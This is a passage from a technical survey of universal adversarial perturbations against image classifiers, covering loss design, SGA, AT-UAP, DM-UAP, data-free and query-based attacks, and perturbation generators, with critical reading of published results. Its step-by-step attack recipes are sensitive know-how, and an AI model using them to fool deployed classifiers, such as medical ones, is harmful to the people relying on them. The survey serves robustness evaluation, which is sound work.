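| Time for the 2017 algorithm | 9,856 s | 6,076 s |
| Time for gradient ascent | 482 s | 953 s |

The slower method may need more than ten passes, so the table is better evidence of how fast each attack works than of how strong it can become. The difference in accuracy was smaller on CIFAR-10, at 20.0% against 13.9%.

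Steps that use only the sign of the gradient did far better than steps proportional to the gradient. On a CIFAR-10 network with 95.2% clean accuracy, proportional steps reduced the accuracy to 42.6% and sign steps reduced it to 13.8%. Adam, an optimiser that averages past gradients and rescales the step for each entry, reduced it to 13.3%. Momentum, which carries past gradients forward without rescaling them, reduced it to 13.1%, so rescaling is not essential. The reported advantage of rescaling is that sign steps and Adam converge faster and depend less on the choice of step size.

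The number of images still matters. On Inception v3, the attack became much stronger once the training set had more than a thousand images, the number of classes in ImageNet. With fewer images, some classes are missing from the set.

### Why the loss needs a cap

The usual training loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the image's label. Later attacks generally use the network's prediction on the clean image as this label. Maximising the loss then lowers the probability of the original prediction, which fits the fooling rate, the fraction of images whose prediction changes.

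Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a few images can dominate the average loss. Suppose one pattern produces a loss of 50 on one image out of ten and leaves the other nine at 0.1, which corresponds to a probability of 90%. The average loss is 5.09. A second pattern cuts the probability to 5% on all ten images, enough for another label to win on each, but its average loss is only 3.0. Maximising the average would therefore favour the first pattern, which fools the classifier on one image, over the second, which fools it on all ten.

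Shafahi and colleagues therefore cap each image's loss at β, replacing ℓ with min(ℓ, β). With β = 9, the first pattern's average falls to 0.99 and the second's stays at 3.0, so the second now correctly scores higher. An image reaches the cap when its label's probability falls to about 0.01%. Beyond that point its gradient is zero, so only images below the cap affect the optimisation. In a test on Inception v3, repeated with five random subsets of the training data, the attack was more successful with β = 9 than without a cap.

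The cap helps because, without it, the gradient of cross-entropy is largest for images that the pattern has already fooled. The gradient with respect to the score of an image's label has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to that label. An image that the network classifies correctly with 99.9% confidence contributes 0.001, while a fooled image with p at 1% contributes 0.99.

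### What other losses push towards

Other losses change which wrong answer the pattern favours. Weng and colleagues list the common ones, and most of them use the logits, the class scores before softmax turns them into probabilities. Write z for the logits of the clean image, z′ for those of the perturbed image and c for the class predicted on the clean image. Three of the alternatives to ordinary cross-entropy are losses that the attacker minimises:

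- The logit margin is z′_c minus the largest other logit in z′. It usually has a floor at −m, so the push stops once another class leads by m.
- The least-likely-class loss is −log p′, where p′ is the perturbed image's probability for the class that scored lowest on the clean image.
- The cosine loss is (z · z′) / (‖z‖ ‖z′‖), the cosine of the angle between the two lists of logits.

An invented example with three classes shows how the losses differ. On a clean image, the network's logits are 3 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and −1 for "truck", which softmax turns into probabilities of 72%, 27% and 1%. The table shows the losses for the clean image and for three possible results of an attack, leaving out the margin's floor. The attacker tries to raise the first loss and lower the others.

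| Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Cross-entropy for "cat" | Logit margin | Least-likely-class loss | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, −1 (clean) | 0.33 | 1 | 4.33 | 1.00 |
| 1, 5, −1 | 4.02 | −4 | 6.02 | 0.72 |
| 1, 0, 4 | 3.07 | −3 | 0.07 | −0.06 |
| −2, −1, 0 | 2.41 | −2 | 0.41 | −0.96 |

All three attacks change the label, so they count equally towards the fooling rate. The first attack, in which "dog", originally the runner-up, wins by a wide margin, scores best under cross-entropy and the margin loss. This fits Weng and colleagues' description of the margin loss as moving an image towards a class similar in meaning to the original. The second scores best under the least-likely-class loss, which depends only on the probability of "truck". The third scores best under the cosine loss because it nearly reverses the whole list of logits.

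Cross-entropy and the margin agree in this example but differ in how they weight images. The margin's gradient with respect to the logits is the same size for every image that hasn't reached the floor, so a confidently classified image counts as much as a doubtful one.

The least-likely-class loss seems awkward for a universal pattern because the least likely class varies from image to image. Cat photographs may optimise the pattern towards "truck" while truck photographs optimise it towards "cat".

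The cosine loss has a different weakness, in that an optimiser could in principle reduce it without changing any label. For example, subtracting 10 from every logit of the clean image leaves the probabilities unchanged but lowers the cosine from 1 to −0.45. This doesn't seem to happen much in practice, since the cosine loss did well when Weng and colleagues tested the losses under the same settings.

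The choice between cross-entropy and logit losses may matter less than these differences suggest. *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) compared capped cross-entropy with a logit loss, using plain stochastic ascent on each of five surrogate networks and testing every perturbation on all five. The logit loss had the higher average fooling rate for three surrogates, by 1.2 to 3.6 points, and the lower one for the other two, by 0.3 and 1.4 points.

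### Noisy gradients: SGA

The gradient from a small batch depends heavily on which images are in it, and taking the sign makes this worse. Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with four pixel values. One batch gives gradients of −0.01, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.70, and the next gives 1.00, 0.02, 0.30 and −0.01. After two sign steps, the second and third values have moved up two steps, but the first and last are back where they started, because a tiny gradient of the opposite sign cancelled each large one. If the attacker adds the gradients before taking the sign, the totals are 0.99, 0.12, 0.35 and 0.69, and all four values move up.

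Larger batches also reduce the noise. Liu and colleagues found that successive gradients became more similar as the batch grew. The fooling rate rose at first, then fell when the batches were very large. They suggest that a smooth gradient leads the search into a sharp peak of the loss, where a pattern works on the training images but fails on slightly different ones. The idea comes from research on training networks, where small, noisy batches tend to give solutions that generalise better.

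Their method, stochastic gradient aggregation (SGA), keeps the small batches but takes the sign of their combined gradient. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, one update works as follows:

1. Draw a large batch of 250 images and make a temporary copy u of the pattern v.
2. Draw 10 of the 250 images at random, compute the loss gradient on them with u added, and take a sign step with u.
3. Add the same gradient, with its size intact, to a running total G.
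4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 100 gradients in the total.
5. Discard u and update the real pattern once, v ← clip(v + α · sign(G)).

The temporary pattern moves around near v, so the 100 gradients come from different images and slightly different patterns. One update takes 1,000 image gradients (100 batches of 10), four times as many as plain ascent computes on the same 250 images.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the improvement came from the extra computation. They ran the same inner steps but kept u as the new pattern, instead of discarding it and using the total gradient. Each small gradient then affects the final pattern only through its sign. This version did clearly worse, which is good evidence that combining gradients before taking the sign itself helps. In their other ablations, they got the best results on VGG-16 with inner batches of 10 and enough inner steps to use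 each image four times on average. Both larger and smaller values did worse.

With VGG-16 as the surrogate, SGA raised the white-box fooling rate from 93.5% to 98.0%. With GoogLeNet as the surrogate, the white-box rate stayed at about 91%, but the same pattern's fooling rate on AlexNet rose from 50.1% to 61.3%. Less noisy gradients can therefore improve a pattern's transfer to another model even when its white-box fooling rate barely changes.

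### Overfitting to easy images: AT-UAP

Some training images lie so close to a decision boundary that almost any pattern will fool them. They may teach the optimiser little about how to fool confidently classified images. AT-UAP, which Li and colleagues published in 2022, deals with this by making each image easier for the network to classify before using it to improve the pattern. In the notation of Zhang, Xu and colleagues, the attack solves

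maximise (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ* + v), where xᵢ* has the lowest loss of all images within Euclidean distance r of xᵢ

The inner problem is the reverse of an ordinary image-specific attack. It changes the image to lower the loss rather than raise it, which makes the network more confident in the image's label. The pattern then has to overcome that extra confidence. Zhang, Xu and colleagues write that this keeps the optimiser from reaching trivial solutions that may not really fool the model.

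If AT-UAP reduces overfitting, it should help most when there are few training images. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report results that allow a check. They computed patterns on AlexNet and VGG-16 together and averaged the fooling rates over six networks, including those two:

| Method | 500 training images | 10,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| Plain stochastic ascent | 37.2% | 67.3% |
| Stochastic ascent with momentum | 54.3% | 69.1% |
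| AT-UAP | 62.0% | 72.2% |

AT-UAP's lead over plain ascent falls from 24.8 points with 500 images to 4.9 with 10,000, as the overfitting explanation predicts. But AT-UAP also uses the Adam optimiser, which includes momentum, and momentum alone accounts for 17.1 of the 24.8 points. Against the middle row, which is a fairer comparison, the lead falls from 7.7 points to 3.1, so the pattern is the same but the effect is much smaller. Even this comparison doesn't fully separate AT-UAP's method from its optimiser, because Adam also rescales the step for each pixel.

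### Overfitting to one set of weights: DM-UAP

A pattern can also overfit the surrogate's weights. Training could have stopped at many slightly different sets of weights that classify images about equally well, and a pattern that exploits the details of one set may fail on the others. Zhang, Xu and colleagues therefore vary the weights as well as the images in their method, DM-UAP. Write θ for the surrogate's weights. The aim is to

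maximise (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ*; xᵢ* + v)

where θᵢ* and xᵢ* are the weights and image that together give the lowest loss, within a distance ρ of θ and r of xᵢ. Setting ρ to zero gives AT-UAP's objective, and setting both to zero gives plain gradient ascent.

A separate set of weights for every image would need far too much memory. The algorithm instead computes one set for each batch, uses it once and throws it away. In the paper's main settings, ρ is 1, r is 32, a batch has 125 images and the computation lasts 20 epochs, or passes through the training set. The limits grow steadily over these epochs, so halfway through, in epoch 10, they are 0.5 and 16. One iteration in that epoch goes as follows:

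1. Draw 125 images and record the labels that the original network predicts for them.
2. Copy the weights and take ten gradient steps that lower the loss on the clean images. The algorithm scales each step to a length of exactly 0.05, so the copy can't end up more than 0.5 from the original.
3. Copy the images and take ten steps of length 2 that lower the loss of each image under the new weights. Ten such steps could cover a distance of 20, so the algorithm brings any image that strays further than 16 from its original back to that limit.
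4. Add the pattern to the changed images, run them through the changed network and compute the gradient of the average loss with respect to the pattern.
5. Move the pattern with Adam in the direction that raises the loss, and cut every entry back to the range from −10/255 to 10/255.
6. Discard the changed weights and images, and start the next batch from the originals.

The network in step 4 fits the batch better than the original did, so it is harder for a pattern to raise the loss. The change to the weights is small. VGG-16 has about 138 million weights, and a distance of 1 spread evenly over them would change each by less than 0.0001.

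The order of steps 2 and 3 matters. Zhang, Xu and colleagues compared four versions on five networks, each in a white-box test with 500 training images. Changing the weights first and the images second always did better than changing neither. The reverse order sometimes did worse than changing neither, and alternating single steps on the weights and the images always did worse. Their explanation is that the weights should adapt only to clean images, because otherwise they fit artificial images and lose accuracy on real ones. The results fit that explanation, but they also show that lowering the loss of weights and images isn't enough to produce a better pattern.

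Another ablation fixed the limits at ρ = 4 and r = 32 from the first epoch. The resulting patterns were weaker than when the limits grew to those values during the computation. The authors compare growing the limits to a curriculum that begins with easy material. An early pattern has little effect on images and weights that have changed a lot in the network's favour, so they may give poor guidance for improving the pattern.

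The ablations of the two limits come closest to separating the effects of the method's parts. Zhang, Xu and colleagues varied ρ from 1 to 16 and r from 1 to 100. At every value, changing both the weights and the images gave a higher fooling rate than changing only one of them. Changing the weights therefore adds something that AT-UAP's changes to the images do not provide. It is harder to tell from the ablations whether this also fixes weak transfer, as the authors intended, because the comparison of orders used only white-box tests. The evidence for better transfer depends on DM-UAP's results on networks not used to compute the pattern.

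## Computing the perturbation without training images or without gradients

Every method described so far needs a set of images and a surrogate whose gradients the attacker can compute, but an evaluator may lack either. A hospital might supply a trained classifier but withhold the patient scans it was trained on. The evaluator can then use a data-free attack, which needs the weights but no real images. A company might keep its weights private and only label the pictures that users upload. The evaluator then has to search for a perturbation by sending images to the victim, and each image sent counts as a query.

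### Why a pattern can do without images

A universal pattern can be computed without photographs, even though it has to work on them. One explanation, mentioned earlier, is that a strong pattern acts like an image and the photograph acts like noise added to it. This view comes from 2020 work by Zhang, Benz, Imtiaz and Kweon, who found that the logits of perturbed images correlate with the logits of the perturbation alone.

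In 2021, Zhang, Benz and colleagues extended the test to untargeted patterns in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*. They run the network on a clean image, on the pattern alone and on their sum, then compute the cosine between the sum's output and each of the other two outputs. Suppose the logits for three classes are (8, 1, 0) for the image, (0, 2, 9) for the pattern and (1, 2, 8) for the sum. The sum's logits have a cosine of 0.99 with the pattern's and 0.15 with the image's, so the pattern dominates the output.

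They made this comparison layer by layer on VGG-16 for 100 images. The combined input resembled the image more in the first few layers and the pattern more in most later ones, most clearly in the deep layers. As the pattern was optimised, its similarity to the combined output rose along with the fooling rate.

If the pattern dominates the output, perturbed images should receive the labels that score highest for the pattern alone. In this experiment, the classes with the highest logits for the pattern alone almost matched those with the highest average logits for the perturbed images. With the pattern added, VGG-16 labelled 90.1% of the 50,000 validation images "brain coral".

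Zhang and colleagues used random noise to test the earlier guess that dominant labels occupy large regions of the image space. The noise changed 42.7% of predictions but produced the label "brain coral" on only 50 images. This result counts less against the guess than it appears to, because a region could be large only in a few directions that random noise almost never takes. Their other experiment is stronger evidence. They computed patterns from the images of a single class, which barely lowered the fooling rate, and found that choosing a different class gave a different dominant label. Region size can't explain that change, because it doesn't depend on which images the attacker used.

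Dominance is an incomplete explanation, though. If it were complete, an attacker should do best by maximising the similarity between the pattern's logits and those of the perturbed image. When Zhang and colleagues tried this, the average white-box fooling rate over five networks fell from 94.2% to 90.5%. *TRM-UAP*, by Liu, Feng and colleagues, also describes an exception, a pattern computed on only the last layers of VGG-16. The network classified the pattern alone as "obelisk", but the most common label for perturbed images was "brass".

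The images that resist a pattern fit the explanation better. Two patterns computed separately on VGG-16 failed on 1,282 and 1,307 of the 50,000 images, and 1,028 images resisted both, compared with about 34 expected by chance. The resistant images tend to have many edges, strong contrast or repeated motifs, so they may be the few whose own features are strong enough to compete with the pattern.

If this account is roughly right, the training images serve mainly as interference that the pattern has to overcome, and artificial interference might work in their place.

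### Maximising activations

The first data-free attack, Fast Feature Fool (2017), leaves out even the interference. An activation is one of the values that a layer passes on to the next. Write Aᵢ(v) for all the activations of convolutional layer i when the input is the pattern alone. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the attack tries to

maximise ‖Aᵢ(v)‖₂ for every layer i, subject to ‖v‖_∞ ≤ ε

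If a pattern produces very large activations, they should outweigh those produced by the photograph it is later added to. The objective uses no labels or images.

Its successor, GD-UAP, is the method of *Generalizable Data-free Objective*. It adds the pattern to a stand-in image z, such as Gaussian noise, and combines the layers in a single sum:

maximise the average over z of Σᵢ log ‖Aᵢ(z + v)‖₂

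The logarithm stops one layer from dominating the sum. If one layer's activations have length 1,000 and another's have length 10, doubling either adds 0.69 to the total. When most of the pattern's entries have reached the budget and the pattern has almost stopped changing, GD-UAP shrinks it so that the optimisation can continue.

The choice of z makes a large difference. With a budget of 10/255, GD-UAP changed 45.5% of VGG-16's predictions without any information about real images. It changed 63.1% with a "range prior", which gives the stand-in images the same range of pixel values as photographs, and 72.8% with 49 photographs.

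Large activations don't guarantee a changed label, so the attacker needs a way to decide when to stop. GD-UAP uses the Pascal VOC photographs mentioned earlier for this, and TRM-UAP also tests the fooling rate on a substitute dataset at regular intervals. A "data-free" method therefore usually computes gradients without real images, but the attacker may still use some to decide when to stop.

### Making substitute images

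*Ask, Acquire and Attack* (2018) makes its own training images from the surrogate. It starts from an arbitrary input and adjusts the pixels until the surrogate confidently assigns it to a chosen class. The resulting "class impression" need not look like a photograph, but it contains what the surrogate associates with the class. The attack then trains a second network on these impressions to produce perturbations, which changed 73.9% of predictions on average over five networks. The method is laborious because the number of impressions grows with the number of classes. Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, add that images made this way overfit the surrogate, which often weakens transfer.

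Zhang and colleagues found a substitute that takes less computation. They reasoned that an artificial image should be smooth over small areas, as photographs are, and should mix coarse and fine detail. Their "jigsaw" images are coloured patchworks that meet both conditions and can be generated during the optimisation. The attack adds the pattern to each jigsaw image and uses the cosine loss described earlier to minimise the cosine between the logits with and without the pattern. It doesn't need class labels, which jigsaw images lack.

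They kept this loss fixed and changed only the artificial images. These are the average white-box fooling rates on AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, with a budget of 10/255:

| Artificial images | Average fooling rate |
|---|---|
| Uniform random noise | 61.4% |
| Flat colours | 62.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 67.9% |
| Jigsaw, one level of detail | 79.4% |
| Jigsaw, varying detail | 84.1% |

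Nearly half of the 16-point gain over Gaussian noise comes from GoogLeNet, where the fooling rate rose from 48.7% to 87.6%. Images without objects can evidently replace photographs quite well if their statistics are similar enough.

Zhang and colleagues report that their average with jigsaw images is slightly above the 82.5% of the original 2017 algorithm, which used 10,000 photographs. But that algorithm is a weak baseline, since their own cosine loss reached 94.2% with ImageNet training images. Replacing those photographs with jigsaw images therefore lowered the average by about ten points. Half of that drop comes from ResNet-152, which fell from 90.2% to 65.4%.

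The effect of a jigsaw pattern also depends on image size. The VGG-16 pattern, computed at 224 × 224 pixels, changed 89.5% of predictions at that size but only 54.1% at 168 × 168. Resizing the pattern at random during the computation raised the rate at 168 × 168 to 64.3% but lowered the rate at 224 × 224 to 86.2%.

### The ratio of positive to negative activations: TRM-UAP

Most convolutional networks apply ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, after each convolution. The GD-UAP objective measures activations after ReLU. If a convolution outputs −0.1, ReLU turns it into 0 and the objective gives no gradient for raising it, although a small change to the perturbation might make it positive.

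TRM-UAP, published in 2023, therefore works with the values before ReLU. Write C⁺ᵢ for the positive outputs of convolution i and C⁻ᵢ for the negative ones, with the rest set to zero in each case. The aim is to

maximise Σ log ‖C⁺ᵢ(x + v)‖₂ − α Σ log ‖C⁻ᵢ(x + v)‖₂

where x is an artificial image and α sets the weight of the negative part. Raising the objective enlarges the positive outputs and shrinks the negative ones, and some of the latter cross zero. The first sum covers only the first l′ convolutions and the second only the first l″. Early layers respond to general features such as edges and textures, which different networks share, while later layers respond to features more specific to one network. Liu and colleagues expected a pattern aimed at the early layers to transfer better. If the first sum covers every layer and the second covers none, the objective reduces to that of GD-UAP.

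The artificial images are Gaussian noise and jigsaws. They start simple and become more complex as the optimisation proceeds, because starting with complex images makes it hard for the perturbation to converge.

On ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet, including the negative part raised the fooling rate by roughly 8 to 18 points. Liu and colleagues chose α and the two cut-offs separately for each network. For ResNet-152 they dropped the last 70% of layers from the first sum and the last 80% from the second, while for AlexNet they kept every layer in the first sum. Someone testing an unfamiliar network would have to find suitable values again, and measuring which ones work best takes images.

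### Using the pattern as its own training image: PSP-UAP

PSP-UAP, the method of Lee and colleagues, builds on the finding that a universal pattern acts like an image. When they fed one of their patterns to DenseNet-121, the network classified the whole pattern as "safe", but classified separate regions of it as "brain coral", "puck" and "slot". A half-finished pattern can therefore supply varied material for its own training. One iteration goes as follows:

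1. Add random noise to the current pattern and treat the sum as a picture.
2. Cut ten random regions out of it and enlarge each to full size.
3. Choose rotation, rescaling or shuffling of blocks, and apply it to each region with and without the current pattern added.
4. Compare the network's class probabilities for the two versions. Give a region more weight if the pattern has changed its probabilities little.
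5. Update the pattern to increase the activations of the regions that contain it, using the weights from step 4, and clip it to the budget.

The weight in step 4 is 1 divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The published loss has the form log(w · a), where w is the weight and a is the size of the activations. Since log(w · a) = log w + log a, a weight that stays constant during the step would not affect the gradient. Anyone reproducing the method should therefore check how the code applies the weight.

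The transformations in step 3 come from image-specific attacks, where they improve transfer. Lee and colleagues found that they weakened the attack when applied to plain random noise but strengthened it when applied to regions of the pattern. Shuffling or rotating noise only produces more noise, which provides little useful information for training the pattern.

Lee and colleagues also used real images to choose the settings for PSP-UAP. According to their supplement, they selected the transformation ranges and the number of regions using 1,000 ImageNet training images. The results were fairly stable across most values, so an evaluator without such images could probably use the published settings with little effect on the results.

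### Attacking the linear layers: IntriUAP

Yan and Tian (2025), in *Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models*, use the weights directly and need no artificial images. They study networks that alternate linear layers with nonlinear layers whose Lipschitz constant is 1, such as ReLU. These nonlinear layers can't increase the distance between two inputs, so only the linear layers can amplify a small perturbation.

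For a linear layer with weight matrix W, the most that a perturbation can grow is a factor equal to the largest singular value:

‖Wv‖₂ ≤ σ_max ‖v‖₂

The two sides are equal when v points along the matching right singular vector. IntriUAP aligns the perturbation with this vector in every linear layer. Khrulkov and Oseledets also used singular vectors, but took them from Jacobians, which depend on the image. IntriUAP can work without images because it uses the weight matrices, which are the same for every image.

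The weak point of the argument is that the product of these factors is only an upper limit on how much a perturbation grows through the whole network. The growth reaches that limit if the output of each layer lines up with the most sensitive direction of the next. Yan and Tian nevertheless report highly competitive white-box results, and transfer equal to the best data-free method on networks that fit their theory. Their attack's success rate fell by just 4% when the attacker could see only half of the victim's linear layers.

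### How the data-free attacks compare

The table shows white-box fooling rates on the ImageNet validation images with a budget of 10/255. The attack in the last row uses real training images. "AT-UAP on noise" is the attack from the previous section run on random noise instead of photographs.

| Attack | AlexNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Feature Fool | 80.9 | 47.1 | 43.6 | 56.4 | – | – |
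| GD-UAP with range prior | 87.0 | 63.1 | 64.7 | 71.4 | 37.3 | 64.7 |
| GD-UAP, rerun for TRM-UAP | 85.2 | 90.0 | 87.3 | 45.9 | 46.0 | 70.9 |
| Ask, Acquire and Attack | 89.0 | 71.6 | 72.8 | 75.3 | 60.7 | 73.9 |
| Jigsaw images, cosine loss | 91.1 | 89.5 | 86.8 | 87.6 | 65.4 | 84.1 |
| TRM-UAP | 93.5 | 94.3 | 91.4 | 85.3 | 67.5 | 86.4 |
| AT-UAP on noise | 96.7 | 94.5 | 92.9 | 82.6 | 73.2 | 88.0 |
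| PSP-UAP | 91.8 | 96.3 | 94.7 | 81.4 | 85.7 | 90.0 |
| Cosine loss, real images | 96.5 | 97.4 | 96.4 | 90.5 | 90.2 | 94.2 |

The two GD-UAP rows show that small differences in such a table can be misleading. When Liu and colleagues reran GD-UAP under the same conditions as their own attack, its fooling rate rose by 27 points on VGG-16 and fell by almost as much on GoogLeNet. Most of the gaps between neighbouring rows are far smaller than these changes.

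PSP-UAP leads because of its result on ResNet-152, where it beats the next-best data-free attack by 12.5 points. The older jigsaw method does better on GoogLeNet.

An evaluator who can find even a few photographs should probably use them. Zhang and colleagues used 32 images, with heavy cropping, rotation and flipping, and got white-box fooling rates of 93.5% on VGG-16 and 91.8% on ResNet-50. PSP-UAP, which uses no training images, reached 96.3% on VGG-16 and 77.6% on ResNet-50.

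PSP-UAP's success also depends on the type of network. Lee and colleagues tested it on DeiT3, a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another instead of using stacked convolutions. The pattern changed only 9.5% of DeiT3's predictions, about the same share as random noise changes on older networks, and TRM-UAP changed 6.7%. Both attacks were designed around convolutional activations. They did much better on ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional network, where PSP-UAP changed 86.6% of predictions and TRM-UAP changed 40.7%.

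### Does PSP-UAP beat attacks that use images?

Lee and colleagues claim that their attack surpasses methods that use training data. They tested it against two such methods, SGA and the version of AT-UAP that uses photographs. They say that both make full use of the target dataset, but they do not report how many images each received. The number matters especially for AT-UAP, which was about ten points stronger with 10,000 images than with 500 in the comparison described earlier.

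In white-box tests the claim is false, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. Both rivals had higher fooling rates on all five networks. The claim concerns averages over the five victims, but these include the surrogate itself. Taking the surrogate out leaves four victims for each pattern, and gives these averages:

| Surrogate | SGA | AT-UAP with images | PSP-UAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 53.2% | 50.2% | 66.5% |
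| VGG-16 | 62.0% | 59.5% | 70.5% |
| VGG-19 | 63.5% | 58.9% | 67.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 69.1% | 67.3% | 77.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 71.8% | 66.3% | 70.1% |

PSP-UAP outperforms SGA by 4 to 13 points on four of the five surrogates and does slightly worse on GoogLeNet, so the claim mostly holds for transfer between these networks.

The comparison doesn't show that photographs are a handicap, because PSP-UAP rotates, rescales and shuffles its training material. These transformations are known to help transfer, and neither SGA nor AT-UAP normally includes them. A fairer test would apply them to photographs too. The comparison also leaves out DM-UAP, a stronger attack that uses images and was published in the same year.

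### Ready-made patterns and procedural noise

An attacker without the victim's gradients can use a ready-made pattern that requires no computation. Zhang and colleagues added a checkerboard to ImageNet photographs and measured the accuracy of eight networks, with a budget of 0.1 of the full range, or 25.5/255. Average accuracy fell to 25.3% with the checkerboard, compared with 32.3% with vertical stripes, 35.9% with horizontal stripes and 67.3% with uniform random noise. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore comes from the pattern's regularity.

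The checkerboard requires no queries, images or surrogate network. Zhang and colleagues compared it with gradient attacks, including one that trained a substitute network on the full training set and computed a separate perturbation for each image. That attack reduced average accuracy to 36.2%, but the checkerboard lowered accuracy further on five of the eight networks. The perturbation budget in this comparison was more than two and a half times the usual 10/255, so the result is weak evidence of how well a checkerboard works at the smaller budget. Combining the checkerboard with the removal of fine detail from each photograph reduced average accuracy to 20.8%, but the detail removed depends on the image, so the combined perturbation is no longer universal.

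*Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples* makes perturbations from procedural noise, which is texture that computer graphics programs generate from a formula. Perlin noise gives smooth, cloud-like or marbled textures, and Gabor noise adds up many small striped patches. A few settings, such as the spacing and direction of the stripes, determine the whole pattern, so the attacker searches over those settings instead of using one fixed pattern or searching over all 150,528 pixel values.

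The attacker generates a texture from a formula, adds it to some images, queries the target classifier and uses the results to choose the formula's next settings. Trying 100 settings on 64 images would take 6,400 queries. The search can only find patterns that the formula can produce.

### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary search can change every pixel separately. It keeps a population of candidate patterns, scores each by querying the victim, and combines the better ones into a new generation. The version in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* stores each pixel change as a decimal number, where an earlier method used whole numbers. It scores a candidate v by

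fitness = misclassification rate − λ · max(0, ‖v‖ − ε)

The penalty applies only when the pattern is longer than ε, a limit that falls from 85 to 35 during the search. To choose parents, the search draws small random groups of patterns and takes the best from each. A child takes each pixel value from either parent with equal probability, and the search then randomly replaces 0.5% of the values in some children. Another step sets some values to zero until the pattern is short enough.

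The search discards every parent after each generation. When it kept the best pattern so far, it got stuck on a large random one from the first generation, because none of that pattern's smaller descendants scored higher. It also draws a new batch of 64 images every four generations. Drawing new images every generation made the scores too erratic, and using the same images throughout would have led to overfitting.

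The search uses a population of 50 and runs for 64 generations, which implies 50 × 64 × 64, or about 205,000, queries. The pattern reduced GoogLeNet's accuracy from 69.8% to 40.6%. Although the search queried only GoogLeNet, the pattern also reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 30.9% and that of the vision transformer ViT-B/16 from 81.1% to 58.2%.

The search mainly made the pattern smaller. In the paper's illustration, the misclassification rate rose only from 51.6% in the first generation to 54.7% in the last, a difference of two images in a batch of 64. Over the full search, the pattern's length fell from about 110 to about 40. Random noise of the final length would have been a useful control.

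The paper compares its attack only with the earlier evolutionary method, which brought GoogLeNet down to 44.6% in 1,408 generations with a far more visible pattern. Other results allow a rough comparison with gradient attacks. In the test by Shafahi and colleagues, gradient ascent used 50,000 image gradients to cut the same network's accuracy to 19.8%. The PSP-UAP pattern computed on ResNet-152 changed 76.0% of GoogLeNet's predictions without querying GoogLeNet for the gradient. The size limits differ, since the evolutionary attack has no cap of 10 on each pixel value. Its mean squared change of just under 50 corresponds to a Euclidean length of at most 2,740, while a cap of 10 allows up to 3,880. Even so, someone with a similar network to use as a surrogate has little reason to make 205,000 queries for this search.

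### Estimating the gradient from queries

Zeroth-order optimisation estimates the gradient from the victim's outputs. The attacker changes one input value by a tiny amount β and divides the resulting change in loss by β. Repeating this for every input value approximates the full gradient and takes one query per value plus one for the unchanged image. A single gradient estimate takes 785 queries for a 28 × 28 image of a digit and 150,529 for a standard 224 × 224 colour image from ImageNet.

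A cheaper estimate uses ℓ random directions q₁, …, q_ℓ instead of all d inputs:

ĝ = (d/ℓ) Σⱼ [f(v + βqⱼ) − f(v)]/β · qⱼ

In *A Proximal Stochastic Variance Reduced Zeroth-order Algorithm using Structured Finite-Differences*, Rando, Traoré and colleagues (2025) make these directions perpendicular to one another, so that no two measure the same thing. From time to time, they also compute an accurate gradient over all images at a reference pattern. At each step in between, they use the same directions to estimate the gradient on a few images at both the current pattern and the reference pattern. They then use the difference between the two estimates, in which shared errors cancel out, to correct the accurate gradient.

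The method was tested on a classifier of MNIST digits trained with defensive distillation, which is meant to make networks harder to attack. Each attack was allowed 10 million function evaluations and computed one pattern for all images of a single digit (4, 9 or 1), so the patterns are universal only within a class. A penalty, rather than a fixed limit, kept the patterns small. Over ten runs, the new method lowered the classifier's accuracy faster than the other attacks for all three digits.

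The experiment compared only zeroth-order methods, so it shows which way of estimating gradients is most efficient, not how much an attacker loses by having to estimate them. It also does not show that the approach is practical for larger images. On ImageNet, the same 10 million evaluations would be enough for a single estimate of the full gradient on only 66 images.

The method may not work at all on a real service. Rando and colleagues set β, which controls the size of the change to the image, to 0.00001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is hundreds of times smaller than the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, so saving the image would erase the change. The attacker also needs the victim's scores or probabilities, because such a small change almost never alters the label. A search that only counts wrong labels, such as the evolutionary one, would still work on a service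 with these limits.

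## Training a network that produces perturbations

Most attacks described so far adjust the pixel values of one pattern directly. An attacker can instead train a neural network, called a generator, to output the pattern. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to turn random numbers into realistic pictures while another network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Here the surrogate replaces the discriminator, and its weights stay fixed.

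Write G for the generator and z for the noise fed into it. One training step goes as follows:

1. Run z through the generator to get G(z), which has the same size as an image.
2. Scale G(z) to fit the budget. The result is the pattern v.
3. Add v to a batch of training images, clip them to valid pixel values and run them through the surrogate.
4. Compute a loss that is low when the surrogate's predictions are wrong.
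5. Backpropagate the loss through the surrogate and into the generator, and update the generator's weights.

The first half of step 5 gives the same gradient with respect to v that gradient ascent uses. The attacker then backpropagates it to the weights of the network that produced v.

### Fixed noise and varying noise

According to *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (Hayes and Danezis, 2017), three research groups released such generators within four days of one another. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017) was first by twelve hours. Its method, GAP, draws one random noise image z and feeds it to the generator at every step. It then multiplies the output G(z) by min(1, ε/‖G(z)‖), where ε is the perturbation budget. If the largest entry has magnitude 40 and the budget is 10, every entry shrinks to a quarter of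 its size. This keeps the entries in proportion, whereas clipping would reduce only those with magnitude above 10. For untargeted attacks, GAP trains the generator to minimise either −log H, where H is the surrogate's cross-entropy for the true label, or log H, with H computed for the least likely class instead.

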